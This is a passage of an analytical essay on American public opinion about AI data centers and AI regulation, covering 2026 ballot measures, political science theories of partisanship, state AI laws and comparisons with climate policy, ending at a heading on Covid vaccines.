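By early March 2026, legislators had filed data center moratorium bills in at least 12 states, from Vermont to Oklahoma, where one bill would halt construction until November 2029. New York's legislature passed a data center bill in June. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, had not signed it by July, when she issued an executive order pausing state environmental permits for up to a year. In Texas, Republican governor Greg Abbott froze several pending projects until an audit was complete, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local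 AI data centers in 2026 poll*. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had courted data centers, but in February he proposed that developers supply or pay for their own power.

Abbott's freeze contradicted what Trump was telling communities. Trump wrote on social media that the only reason to refuse data centers was a wish to be "backwards and poor". Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, nevertheless backed a pause in August. By October Trump had softened a little and was encouraging developers to pay a "dividend" to their neighbors.

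Congress did less. The House passed a bill in September that would have asked states to consider protecting customers from higher power bills, but it failed in the Senate. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centers.

Politicians, at least at the top, seem to have followed voters. Opposition in Heatmap's poll had reached 70% by May, before Hochul's order or Rogers's change of position. Party leaders may be starting to shape opinion in turn. In October, nearly half of Americans named Republicans as the party keenest to build data centers, up from 38% in January. Democrats ran almost 80% of the 579 campaign ads about data centers in the closest races for Congress and governor, and virtually all the ads were negative.

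### The November ballot measures

Voters in ten states decided local measures on data centers on November 3, 2026, and opponents of the centers won nearly all of them. News reports gave several different totals. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) sorts the measures for Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections, and its breakdown reconciles most of those totals.

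| Result | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 27 of 28 | Limits on data centers, or statements of opposition, that voters approved on November 3 |
| 13 of 13 | Measures favorable to data centers that voters defeated on November 3 |
| 40 of 41 | The two groups above combined |
| 42 of 42 | Miklian's count for November |
| 46 of 47 | Ballotpedia's count for the year up to November 13, including six earlier votes |

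Talking Points Memo described the 40 results as approvals of measures limiting construction, but 13 were defeats of proposals that would have helped data centers. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for several kinds of development. Miklian may have left this vote out because it wasn't specifically about data centers. Leaving it out would give 40 of 40, so he must also have included two questions that Ballotpedia didn't, or split some measures differently. The yearly total comes from *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026), which listed four more votes for December.

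Of the 41 measures, five were complete bans, three were six-month moratoriums, and nine were only advisory. Some will be hard to reverse. When voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers in June, a supporter told Governing that future city councils could not overturn the ban.

These results don't show how the country as a whole would vote. Ohio alone had 21 of the 41 measures in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Citizens' petitions had produced 31 of the 38 measures counted in September in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026), and people tend to organize petitions where a project has already angered their neighbors. The votes do show that opposition extends beyond Democratic states. Communities in Florida, Kansas and Ohio, all of which Trump won in 2024, approved full or partial bans.

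### Did data centers decide any races?

Ohio's Senate race is the most plausible case of data centers affecting a result. The Democrat, Sherrod Brown, called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned the industry in August that Husted could lose over the issue, and in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on construction. But Brown had represented Ohio in the Senate for 18 years, and Democrats did very well nationally in 2026. They won Congress and gained state legislative seats in 33 states, many more than the ten with ballot measures. Gains that broad would have helped Brown whatever he said about data centers.

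The Massachusetts researchers suggest that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have contributed to their losses. Their survey shows opposition to data centers, but not that it changed anyone's vote. Politico's October poll offers slightly more direct evidence. In that poll, 41% of respondents said they would be less inclined to vote for a Republican who favored a local data center, and 39% said the same of a Democrat, so supporting one would hurt either party about equally. Opposing one would help Democrats more, with 47% saying it would make them more likely to support a Democrat and 36% a Republican.

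People are bad at predicting what would change their vote, though, and 46% didn't know where their own House candidate stood. Some Republicans probably lost votes over the issue, but nobody has yet shown that any of them lost a seat because of it.

### Is this support for AI safety?

Annenberg's surveys provide the best test of whether fear of AI drove the change, because they asked about data centers, AI and regulation at both dates. Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points, but the share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, within the margin of error, and the share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. If fear of AI had driven the change, those shares should have risen too. Heavy AI users were much less gloomy about AI than people who never used it, but 60% of them opposed a local data center, compared with 64% of nonusers.

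CNBC's October survey found that Trump's supporters also viewed AI development and local data centers differently. Nearly 55% of those who identified with his MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% favored a pause. But 40% opposed a data center within 10 miles of home and 29% supported one, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). Even if everyone who favored a pause also opposed a nearby data center, about a third of those opposed to the data center did not favor a pause.

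In an experiment at the University of Virginia, researchers compared reactions to data centers with reactions to warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. They concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities but judge a data center by their view of the whole AI industry, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026). This fits with a dislike of AI companies, but not necessarily with concern about safety, since people may resent the industry over jobs, prices or its political power.

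Change Research also asked about data centers with and without mentioning AI. Nationally, 55% opposed them when the question mentioned AI and 51% when it didn't, a difference barely larger than the margin of error. For local construction, the wording made almost no difference. However, many people may already connect data centers with AI even when the question doesn't mention it.

Some people who oppose local data centers also want more AI regulation. In Annenberg's July survey, 69% of Democrats opposed local data centers and 80% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, so at least 49% must hold both views. Among Republicans the shares were 54% and 58%, so the overlap could be as small as 12%. A campaign that combined the two causes could count on about half of Democrats but perhaps very few Republicans.

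Towns and companies could also settle disputes over data centers without advancing AI safety. Companies can answer complaints about bills by building their own power plants or paying the neighbors. In the University of Virginia's June survey, the median person who didn't support a local data center would change their mind for a $10,000 tax rebate, though 22% wanted more than $1 million. Such a deal might persuade a town to accept a data center even if no one has tested a frontier model for safety. If the town refuses, the company can look for another site and train the same model there.

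## How an issue becomes partisan

Republican voters turned against local data centers while Trump was urging towns to accept them, but over roughly the same period, the two parties' views of AI companies diverged in line with their leaders' positions. Political scientists have three well-known accounts of how party and opinion affect each other, and each implies something different for AI. If voters copy their leaders, their views can change as fast as the leaders' do. If they react against what the government has just done, support for safety rules may grow while the rules are weak and shrink once they are strong. And if a party builds a reputation on an issue, the division can outlast the politicians who began it.

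### Party cues

A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders that tells its voters what position to take. Few people have time to study an issue like preemption, so many adopt the view of a politician they already trust. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller broke this process into steps. People first have to receive a message, which is more likely if they follow politics. They then accept it unless they notice that it clashes with their own leanings, and a party label often alerts them to the clash. When a pollster calls, they average whatever considerations come to mind rather than report a settled opinion.

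On this model, when leaders of both parties agree, attentive voters on both sides should be the most likely to share their view. When leaders disagree, attentive voters should be the furthest apart, because they hear their own side's arguments and know to reject the other's. Zaller found both patterns in surveys about the Vietnam War. In 1964, when most leaders backed the war, better-informed liberals and conservatives both supported it more than less-informed ones did. By 1970 the leaders had split, and the best-informed liberals and conservatives disagreed the most.

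Voters might also match their party because they chose the party that agreed with them. To find out whether party or opinion comes first, Gabriel Lenz used surveys of the same people before and after an issue became prominent. One case in his *Follow the Leader?* (2012) is George W. Bush's 2000 campaign proposal to let workers invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market. As voters learned where the candidates stood, few switched candidates over the proposal, but many changed their view of it to match the candidate they already preferred.

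For *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope asked people about policies on which Trump had taken both sides, such as the minimum wage. They randomly assigned respondents to hear that Trump supported the liberal position, to hear that he supported the conservative one, or to hear nothing about him. Republicans tended to move toward whichever position they heard he had taken, especially if they approved of him or knew little about politics. Self-described conservatives also moved left when they heard he had taken the liberal position, which conservative principles can't explain.

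Cues seem likely to influence opinion on AI policy. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a paper on attitudes to legal immigration, summarizes earlier research in which cues worked best on complex issues and on people who knew little about politics. *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* (Chong and Mullinix, 2019) reports a survey experiment in which cues mattered less when people could readily classify a policy as liberal or conservative. Most voters would struggle to classify a rule on testing frontier models that way.

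Party cues may be weaker outside the laboratory. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) used real news coverage, which usually contains more information about the policy than an experimenter's one-line description, and found that most people barely changed their views. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) examined why the results vary so much. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), people who received clear information about a policy relied less on their party, but encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference. The Maryland survey on AI testing gave respondents a long briefing, so the agreement it found between the parties may be more durable than most voters' views would be during a campaign.

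### The public as a thermostat

A thermostatic response is the public's tendency to want less of a policy after government supplies more of it, and more after government supplies less. Christopher Wlezien set out the idea in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) with a simple equation:

R = P* − P

P* is the amount of policy the public wants, P is the amount it has, and R is how much more it wants (P* minus P). Suppose people want AI rules with a strictness of 60 on an invented scale and the government supplies 40, so R is 20. If a new president cuts the strictness to 30, R rises to 30, although nobody has changed their mind about how strict the rules should be.

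Wlezien compared American spending on defense and on five areas of social policy with surveys that asked whether the government was spending too much or too little. When spending rose, support for further increases tended to fall. Most poll questions about AI regulation also measure preferences relative to current policy, because they ask whether people want more rules than they have. A rise in support could therefore come from greater fear of AI or from weaker regulation, and the poll alone won't show which.

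If Democrats and Republicans both notice a cut in regulation, both should want more regulation, regardless of party, and their opinions should move in parallel. This depends on people noticing the cut, however, and defense budgets get far more attention than the reporting duties of AI companies.

### Issue evolution and issue ownership

Some issues change the parties themselves. *Issue Evolution* (1989), by Edward Carmines and James Stimson, traces how civil rights did this, using decades of congressional votes, party platforms and surveys. In the 1950s, Republicans in Congress were at least as liberal on civil rights as Democrats, who included Southern segregationists. In 1964 the Democratic president, Lyndon Johnson, signed the Civil Rights Act, and the Republican nominee, Barry Goldwater, opposed it. Party activists were the next to divide along party lines on the issue. Ordinary voters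 gradually noticed the difference between the parties, and their own views and party loyalties then shifted to match it.

Carmines and Stimson describe a sharp break followed by years of slower movement in the same direction. Leaders start the change, as they do with a party cue, but it lasts because activists, candidates and voters realign around the party's new position. A later leader who wants to reverse that position has to fight the party's own members.

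Issue ownership is a party's reputation for handling a problem better than its rival. In *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections* (1996), John Petrocik used the 1980 election as his main case. Democrats traditionally owned social welfare, and Republicans owned defense and taxes. Candidates talked most about the issues their party owned, and did best when voters were thinking about those issues. A bad economy or a failed foreign policy could give the challenger a temporary advantage, which Petrocik called a lease.

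Ownership of an issue gives politicians a reason to make it partisan. A party with an advantage on AI would gain by talking about it and stressing how it differs from the other party, and a joint bill would make those differences harder to see. A party without an advantage would prefer to change the subject.

### How early state laws avoided a party fight

*How New Issues Become Polarized* is the most detailed study of these processes in AI policy and covers state legislatures between 2019 and 2022. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed legislators and then examined how three states passed laws on particular uses of AI. They call the Illinois law and its later amendment a single case, although the two votes differed.

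| Law | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to the workings of software that assesses defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Employers must get applicants' consent before AI reviews their interview videos | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021 | Employers who let AI alone decide who gets an interview must report applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
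| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers must test their own systems for discrimination and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on new facial recognition for police and schools, with interim rules | Some Republicans in favor |

Jacobson and colleagues identify four partisan triggers, which are features of a debate that can set off a party fight or prevent one:

- Problem definition, or what lawmakers say has gone wrong
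- Policy tools, or what the law would make people do
- Stakeholders, or who turns up to support and oppose it
- Placement in a policy subsystem, meaning an established area such as criminal justice, with its own lobbies and old quarrels

Idaho's bill was originally meant to address both racial bias and secrecy. When opponents disputed the bias, its Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, argued instead that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. Legislators removed the requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, and the rest of the bill passed unanimously. In Illinois, by contrast, race entered the debate later, with a 2021 amendment. The amendment called only for reports and carried no penalties, but it still lost some Republican support.

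In Colorado's insurance debate, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the bill or wanted radical changes to it, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. A year later, six academics backed the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses testified against it, from a security industry association and the developer Clearview AI. Police who used the technology were divided.

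Businesses sometimes lobby for stricter rules. In Idaho, the main outside champion of regulation was the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail. Software that helps judges release defendants without bail threatens their business. An industry that stands to lose from AI can thus persuade Republicans to support a regulation they might otherwise oppose.

Jacobson and colleagues use "subsystem shopping" to mean choosing a policy area where an issue divides people less. This is possible only while the issue isn't firmly tied to one policy area. Chaney presented his bill as being about how government uses technology, which attracted legislators who had heard about Idaho's trouble with an algorithm for Medicaid, the public health insurance program. In Colorado, supporters combined policing with schools, so the debate didn't follow the usual divisions over crime.

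The legislators surveyed agreed on broad aims but disagreed on who should enforce them. About two-thirds said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose a statement that its social and ethical risks were a major concern. But 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans preferred formal government regulation to softer oversight. Democrats were also far more likely to think the risks outweighed the benefits in policing (51% to 18%) and in autonomous weapons (65% to 29%). The researchers suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accepted a weak law as a first step and Republicans accepted it to avoid further regulation.

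These survey figures are rough. The researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and heard from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. The sample had roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so even if those who replied were typical, the margin of error for a gap between the parties would be about ±18 points. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is larger than that, but the 6-point gap on social and ethical risks is not, and the survey could easily have missed a real gap of 15 points. No legislator from California or Texas took part.

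All of the measures in the case studies became law, so the study can't show which triggers cause a bill to fail. The two Colorado debates differed in subject, witnesses and proposed remedy, so it is hard to say which difference won over the Republicans. None of the laws concerned frontier models, and all of them predate ChatGPT. A safety law for frontier models would share some of the features that helped in Idaho, such as addressing a new problem and calling for openness, but a regulator with power to block a release is the kind of tool that divided the legislators in the survey.

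### How Congress divided

Mathur's count for NOTUS in June 2026 shows how far party leaders and members had moved since those early laws. She found enough material to classify 256 members of Congress, just under half of the total, though her party figures (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents) add up to 255. She usually labeled members critical if they had sponsored a bill for more safeguards or made skeptical statements, and positive if they had called for deregulation to advance AI. She labeled those in between mixed.

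This method tends to count support for rules as criticism of AI. But a member can sponsor a safety bill because they want the technology to succeed, much as a supporter of air travel can favor aircraft inspections. The method also leaves out members who have said little, who may be the least partisan.

Mathur emailed every member to check the labels. Ten agreed to interviews and 38 more sent statements. Staff for many Democrats objected to "critical", including those of Representative Dave Min of California, who had warned of a "revolution" if Congress didn't prepare for AI. His office then sent a statement that praised AI's innovation and listed its dangers, and NOTUS moved him to "mixed". Only one Democrat objected to "positive", and the only Republican request for a change came from an aide whose boss wanted to move from mixed to very positive.

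After the objections, Mathur moved a dozen Democrats out of the critical group, which left nearly 60% of the 134 Democrats in it. Without that change, the share would have been about 69%, almost the same as the nearly 70% of Republicans she classed as positive. The Democrats' final figure therefore reflects, at least in part, how they wanted to appear. Fewer than 15% of each party took the position more common in the other party.

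Members gave Trump much of the credit or blame. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, told Mathur that the president's hands-off approach had "really set things back in Congress". Vince Fong, a California Republican, called Trump the strongest voice for American leadership in AI. Both comments fit the idea that the president's position influenced his party's members, though Republicans who already disliked regulation may have needed little persuasion.

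### What should have happened after January 2025

After returning to office, Trump changed federal AI policy and gave the public a series of cues about it. He revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that summer the White House published an AI Action Plan that opposed government regulation of AI programs, according to the Program for Public Consultation. Fortune (2025) reported that he also appeared with technology executives to announce big AI projects, and that in December he signed an order against state AI laws. Sanders and Schneier (2026) noted in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that the order directed his administration to sue states that regulated AI and to withhold funds from them.

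Each mechanism leads to a different prediction about the voters.

| Mechanism | Republicans | Democrats | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party cues | Warmer to AI, cooler to rules | Cooler to AI, keener on rules | Widens soon after leaders speak |
| Thermostatic response | Keener on rules | Keener on rules | Roughly steady |
| Issue evolution and ownership | Small change at first | Small change at first | Widens for years and outlasts the president |

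Much of the shift in opinion on AI came too early for party leaders to have driven it, so events can evidently move both parties without much prompting from them. Worry about AI rose in both parties between 2021 and 2023. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found a similar shift among local officials, whom they surveyed in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. Support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republican officials and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, narrowing the gap from 32 points to 16.

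Cues from party leaders do fit the change in the companies' reputations. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's partisan gap grew over the period when the White House changed hands and AI advanced faster. But two surveys two years apart can't show whether the gap opened before or after Trump embraced the industry. The fall in Republican worry between 2023 and 2025 is just as hard to attribute to him, since he was president for only the last five months of that period. The best-timed evidence is Pew Research Center's (2025) March 2025 survey, in which Republicans were already more trusting than Democrats on AI regulation. A shift so soon after Trump took office is very quick for issue evolution, though Republicans' trust in their own president could explain it.

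Republican voters mostly didn't follow Trump on AI regulation. In a May 2026 poll by Politico, only 13% of Trump's voters wanted the government to stay out of AI. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told Politico that Republican voters were "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome". Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* found that his voters in Republican states were more supportive of candidates who would regulate AI companies, though the institute campaigns for such rules. Voters have moved against the president's advice even more clearly on local data centers.

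Defenders of the cue account can reply that many Republicans may never have received the cue, since 42% had no opinion of Trump's AI policy as late as September 2026. Sanders and Schneier complained in March 2026 that few leaders in either party were taking a strong stand. Defenders can also reply that other Republicans heard conflicting cues, from Hawley or from governors who wanted to keep their own states' laws. These points are reasonable, but they make the cue account hard to test, because almost any Republican opinion on AI now matches that of some prominent Republican.

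The thermostatic model explains support for regulation in both parties under a president who opposes it, but it also predicts that support will rise. The share of adults who told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI didn't change between early 2026 and that summer. It might have risen earlier, in 2025, when Trump made his main cuts to federal oversight. Democrats' greater support for rules also complicates the explanation, because it didn't begin with Trump's second term. In an earlier Fox News poll that compared Biden's supporters with Trump's, 82% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans called federal regulation of AI important.

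Trump's June 2026 order could have been a useful test because it added some oversight. If Republicans took their cue from Trump, they should have become more favorable to oversight. If opinion was thermostatic, demand for more oversight should have fallen in both parties. Annenberg's national figure didn't change, but opposite shifts in the two parties could have canceled out, or few people may have heard of the order. The Republicans who favored government review in the poll covered by the Miami Herald answered after the order, so they may have been following Trump rather than defying him.

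Issue ownership has the least evidence behind it so far. Annenberg asked adults whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% said she would have done about the same, a larger share than for any other issue in the survey. The share was 22% in each party. Months later, AP-NORC still found that more people trusted neither party on AI than trusted either one. Congress has divided, as Carmines and Stimson's sequence requires, but most voters hadn't associated the issue with a party.

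Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, tested which messages about AI increase support for Democrats. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the think tank ITIF criticized the firm's survey and called the result a party messaging document. That is a fair criticism of the poll's neutrality, but a party that tests messages on an issue is looking for an advantage there, whether or not it has found one.

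### Experiments with party labels

An experiment could show how much a party label changes support for an AI law without waiting for events. Researchers would describe the same law to everyone, then tell some people that Trump supports it, tell others that Democratic leaders do, and give the rest no label. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with random assignment.

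Two advocacy polls come close to testing the effect of a party label, and both show why random assignment matters. In December 2025, Demand Progress (2025), a progressive group, asked about a bill to stop states from regulating AI. When the question didn't say who proposed the bill, 57% of Democrats opposed it. They were then asked about a bill proposed mainly by "Donald Trump and some Republicans", and 71% wanted Democratic leaders to oppose it. Trump's name may explain part of the 14-point difference, but the second question was about what leaders should do, and the same people had just answered several questions on the subject. Republicans heard only the version that named no sponsor, and 41% supported the bill while 47% opposed it.

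The Center for American Progress (2026), a liberal think tank, told voters that "some Democrats" were proposing to make AI companies pay the full cost of their data centers' power. Support was 97% among Harris voters and 42% among Trump voters. That 55-point gap is very large for a proposal to keep household bills down, and the Democratic label is a likely cause. But everyone in the published comparison saw the label, so its share of the gap is unknown.

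There are better experiments on what people think of AI policy when no party is involved. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented regulations. The regulations varied in whether they put safety or innovation first and in who would be in charge. People chose the safety-first option 12 points more often, and preferences did not differ between left and right. The result on ideology pools all seven countries, so American conservatives and liberals might still differ.

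Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested political arguments without naming a party. In late 2024 they showed some of their 11,418 respondents in the United States, Germany and Italy an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from an invented politician. The optimistic statement reduced the share who wanted the government to act by 2.6 percentage points, and the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7. People moved more after a statement that contradicted their initial view, so the arguments brought opinions closer together. The statements didn't make people more willing to act themselves, and willingness to sign a petition fell by about 3 percentage points after an optimistic or balanced one. That gives politicians little reason to campaign on AI, which may have helped keep the issue from becoming prominent.

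Party labels can undo bipartisan agreement on other subjects. In two experiments on an imaginary trade agreement, Ma and Miles (2025) found that support fell when people learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party supported it. Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025) studied a real decision, the spraying of citrus trees with antibiotics, which the Environmental Protection Agency had endorsed under both Trump and Biden, so they could truthfully credit either administration while keeping the scientific arguments the same. Support fell when people heard that the other party's administration was responsible. Voters might react the same way to a federal office for testing AI models.

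An ordinary party member seems to have less influence than a president. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Americans talk about a political issue with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Participants felt differently about the parties afterward, but they didn't change their positions on the issue, even when the chatbot posed as a member of their own party and disagreed with them. Most of the effects had faded a month later.

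### Beliefs that could become partisan

Voters can divide over AI without a leader telling them to if they already expect different things from it. The political scientist Sophie Borwein and her colleagues surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians on whom AI would help or harm, then grouped them by their pattern of answers. Groups that expected AI to assist workers and lower prices preferred retraining, while those that expected it to replace workers and hurt consumers preferred rules to slow job losses. Dolan (2026) reported in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that these beliefs already lined up with party.

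This seems to conflict with Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that ideology doesn't matter, but the questions were different. Parties have long argued about jobs and prices, so people can apply their existing views. The choice between safety and innovation in a new technology is less familiar. If that explains the difference, AI would become partisan sooner through a debate about layoffs than through one about loss of control, much as the Colorado insurance bill became partisan once the debate turned to discrimination.

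A single survey can't show whether people took these beliefs from their party or chose the party that shared them. Lenz's method could, if researchers interviewed the same voters before and after party leaders took clear positions on AI. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes a project that will survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months. The project, led by Beatrice Magistro, one of Borwein's coauthors, should at least show when beliefs change much more precisely than surveys two years apart.

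A Democratic president who imposed stricter AI rules would provide the test that Trump's June order didn't. If party cues dominate, Democrats should rally to the rules and Republicans should turn against them. If public opinion is thermostatic, support for further regulation should fall somewhat in both parties. Separating cues from issue evolution will take longer, because both begin with leaders who disagree. If the issue has evolved as civil rights did, Democratic voters should keep favoring strict rules even under a later Democratic leader who wants to relax them.

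## Climate policy, Covid vaccines and electric cars

Climate change, Covid vaccines and electric cars all divide Americans by party, and in each case a later government weakened or dropped an earlier one's federal policies. Voters in the two parties began fairly close together on climate and moved apart over a quarter of a century, but they were already far apart on vaccines and electric cars when the main survey series began. Whether the policies survived depended less on how far voters moved than on who held power.

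### Climate: Republican sponsors, few Republican votes

In October 2003 the Senate voted on a bill by John McCain, a Republican, and Joe Lieberman, a Democrat, to limit greenhouse gas emissions through cap-and-trade, in which the government caps total emissions and issues permits that companies can buy and sell. Republicans had some reason to like the method, since President George H. W. Bush had signed a law in 1990 that used it against acid rain. The bill failed by 43 votes to 55, with six Republicans in favor. A second version won only 38 votes in 2005. In 2008, a bill that Lieberman wrote with another Republican, John Warner, got 48 of the 60 votes it needed to end debate. McCain promised cap-and-trade in his presidential campaign that year.

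This period was less bipartisan than people often remember. Republicans sponsored climate bills, and the party nominated one of the sponsors for president, but most Republican senators voted no even in 2003. A Republican sponsor was weak evidence of how the party would vote, and the same may be true of the AI bill that Hawley and Blumenthal are trying to bring to a vote.

A lopsided vote can also hide disagreement. In 1997 the Senate resolved 95–0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that exempted developing countries, such as China, from emissions limits or that would seriously harm the American economy. Senators who wanted a stronger treaty and senators who wanted no treaty could both vote for the resolution. The Senate's 99–1 vote on state AI laws likewise brought together people with quite different aims.

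The last serious attempt at a national cap on emissions came in 2009, under Barack Obama. The House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favor and 44 Democrats against. Senate leaders never brought it to a vote. One of the eight Republicans, Mike Castle of Delaware, lost his party's Senate primary the next year to a more conservative challenger.

Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports voters' views over this period, using a March 2026 poll and older results. Gallup asked whether rising temperatures were due more to pollution from human activities or to natural changes.

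| Percent who blame human pollution | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 72 | 59 | 52 | +20 |
| 2026 | 90 | 65 | 28 | +62 |

The gap grew by 42 points in 25 years, or about 1.7 points a year. Gallup usually interviews around 1,000 people for this poll. With 300 in each party, the margin of error for the change would be about ±11 points, so the growth is real. A simple average of the three groups is 61% in both years, so here too a national figure would hide most of the change. (Gallup's actual figure for 2026 is 64%, because independents are more than a third of the public.)

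Which party moved more depends on the question. On the cause of warming, Republicans moved 24 points and Democrats 18. On worry, Democrats moved much more. An average of 49% of them worried "a great deal" about climate change between 2009 and 2016, and an average of 69% have since. The Republican average fell from 15% to 11%, though the figure for 2026 alone was 6%, a new low.

### Whose leaders moved Republican voters?

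Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republican voters became skeptical of climate science more in reaction to Democratic politicians than by following skeptical Republican ones. On their account, Republican voters heard Democrats talking about climate change in the news, took it to be a Democratic cause and turned against the science. Political scientists call a signal from the side the listener distrusts an out-group cue.

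To test the idea, they combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate skepticism, by year from 1986 to 2014 and by quarter from 2001. They then used software to measure news coverage over the same period, including messages from each party's politicians. Skepticism moved with those messages, especially the Democratic ones, both among Republicans and in the public as a whole. An experiment on 3,000 Americans that varied the party cues gave further evidence that the cues were a cause.

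This is good evidence that Democratic cues can repel Republicans, but it doesn't show how much of the 42 points they account for. Democrats tend to speak most about climate when they have a bill to pass, which is also when Republican politicians and the affected industries fight back hardest, so the two influences are hard to separate in a time series. The experiment avoids that problem, but it recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and they may not react as voters in general do.

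Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, also traced the doubts to politicians' rhetoric. Conservatives who followed the news more were more skeptical of climate change, as Zaller's model would predict, but their doubts about evolution had no such link to the news. A general distrust of scientists therefore can't fully explain why many conservatives reject the scientific consensus on both subjects.

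If Merkley and Stecula are right, a prominent Democrat who campaigns for AI safety could lower Republican support even if no Republican leader opposes it. How often politicians give such cues also depends on events. *Time to Wake Up*, a study of climate speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that legislators' attention to climate responded to news stories and outside events. A serious AI accident would presumably prompt a surge of speeches, exposing voters to many more party cues than they have heard so far.

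### Republican support for wind and solar power

Republicans kept supporting some remedies for climate change long after most of them had stopped worrying about it. In 2020, 65% of Republicans still said the country should prioritize wind and solar power over fossil fuels. By 2026, only 28% did (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans' Shifting Views on Energy Issues*). Democratic support slipped from 91% to 83% over the same period. The gap between the parties more than doubled, from 26 points to 55, growing by almost 5 points a year, nearly three times as fast as the older division over the cause of warming.

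Republican beliefs about the technology changed as well. The share of Republicans who said that solar power was better for the environment than most other energy sources fell from 55% in 2021 to 41% in 2026. Solar power didn't become worse for the environment in that time, so politics is a likely cause. Worries about cost probably contributed to the change in priorities, since energy prices had risen and more than four in ten Republicans said that wind and solar cost consumers more than other sources.

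The parties' views of the government's role were further apart from the start and moved less. In 2022, 54% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats wanted the federal government to encourage wind and solar production. By 2026 the shares were 44% and 85%, so the gap had grown by 8 points. Pew has asked for at least a decade how much the federal government should do about global warming, and the gap between the parties has never been below 51 points, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). In 2026, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted more American climate policy.

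### What became of the climate laws

The emissions bills of the 2000s all failed, so the years of Republican sponsorship left no national cap to repeal. They did leave some smaller measures, such as the 1992 tax credit for wind power, which the Republican senator Chuck Grassley championed. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which required it to regulate them under the much older Clean Air Act.

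Democrats turned from caps to subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which offered about $370 billion for clean energy and climate programs. No Republican in Congress voted for it, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate. Supporters hoped the money would protect the law, because much of it went to factories and power projects in Republican districts. For a while this seemed to work. In August 2024, eighteen House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal the energy tax credits early.

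In July 2025, those of the eighteen who were still in Congress voted for a budget bill that cut the credits substantially. Senators had just removed the ban on state AI regulation from the same bill. To qualify for a credit under the new law, wind and solar projects had to begin construction within a year or be in service by the end of 2027. Congress kept the credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and carbon capture.

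Older measures were no safer than new ones. The 2025 law ended support for wind power that had begun under the first President Bush, and in February 2026 the EPA revoked its 2009 endangerment finding. Both had lasted through earlier Republican administrations, including Trump's first term.

Public opinion may have reacted a little against the reversals. The share of Americans who think the news underestimates climate change rose from 38% to 44% in a year, and Gallup suggests the change in federal policy may be why. This fits the thermostatic account. The share of Republicans who think the news exaggerates the problem fell from 78% to 71%, but each sample included so few Republicans that the drop could easily be noise.

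### Covid vaccines: a gap that closed and reopened

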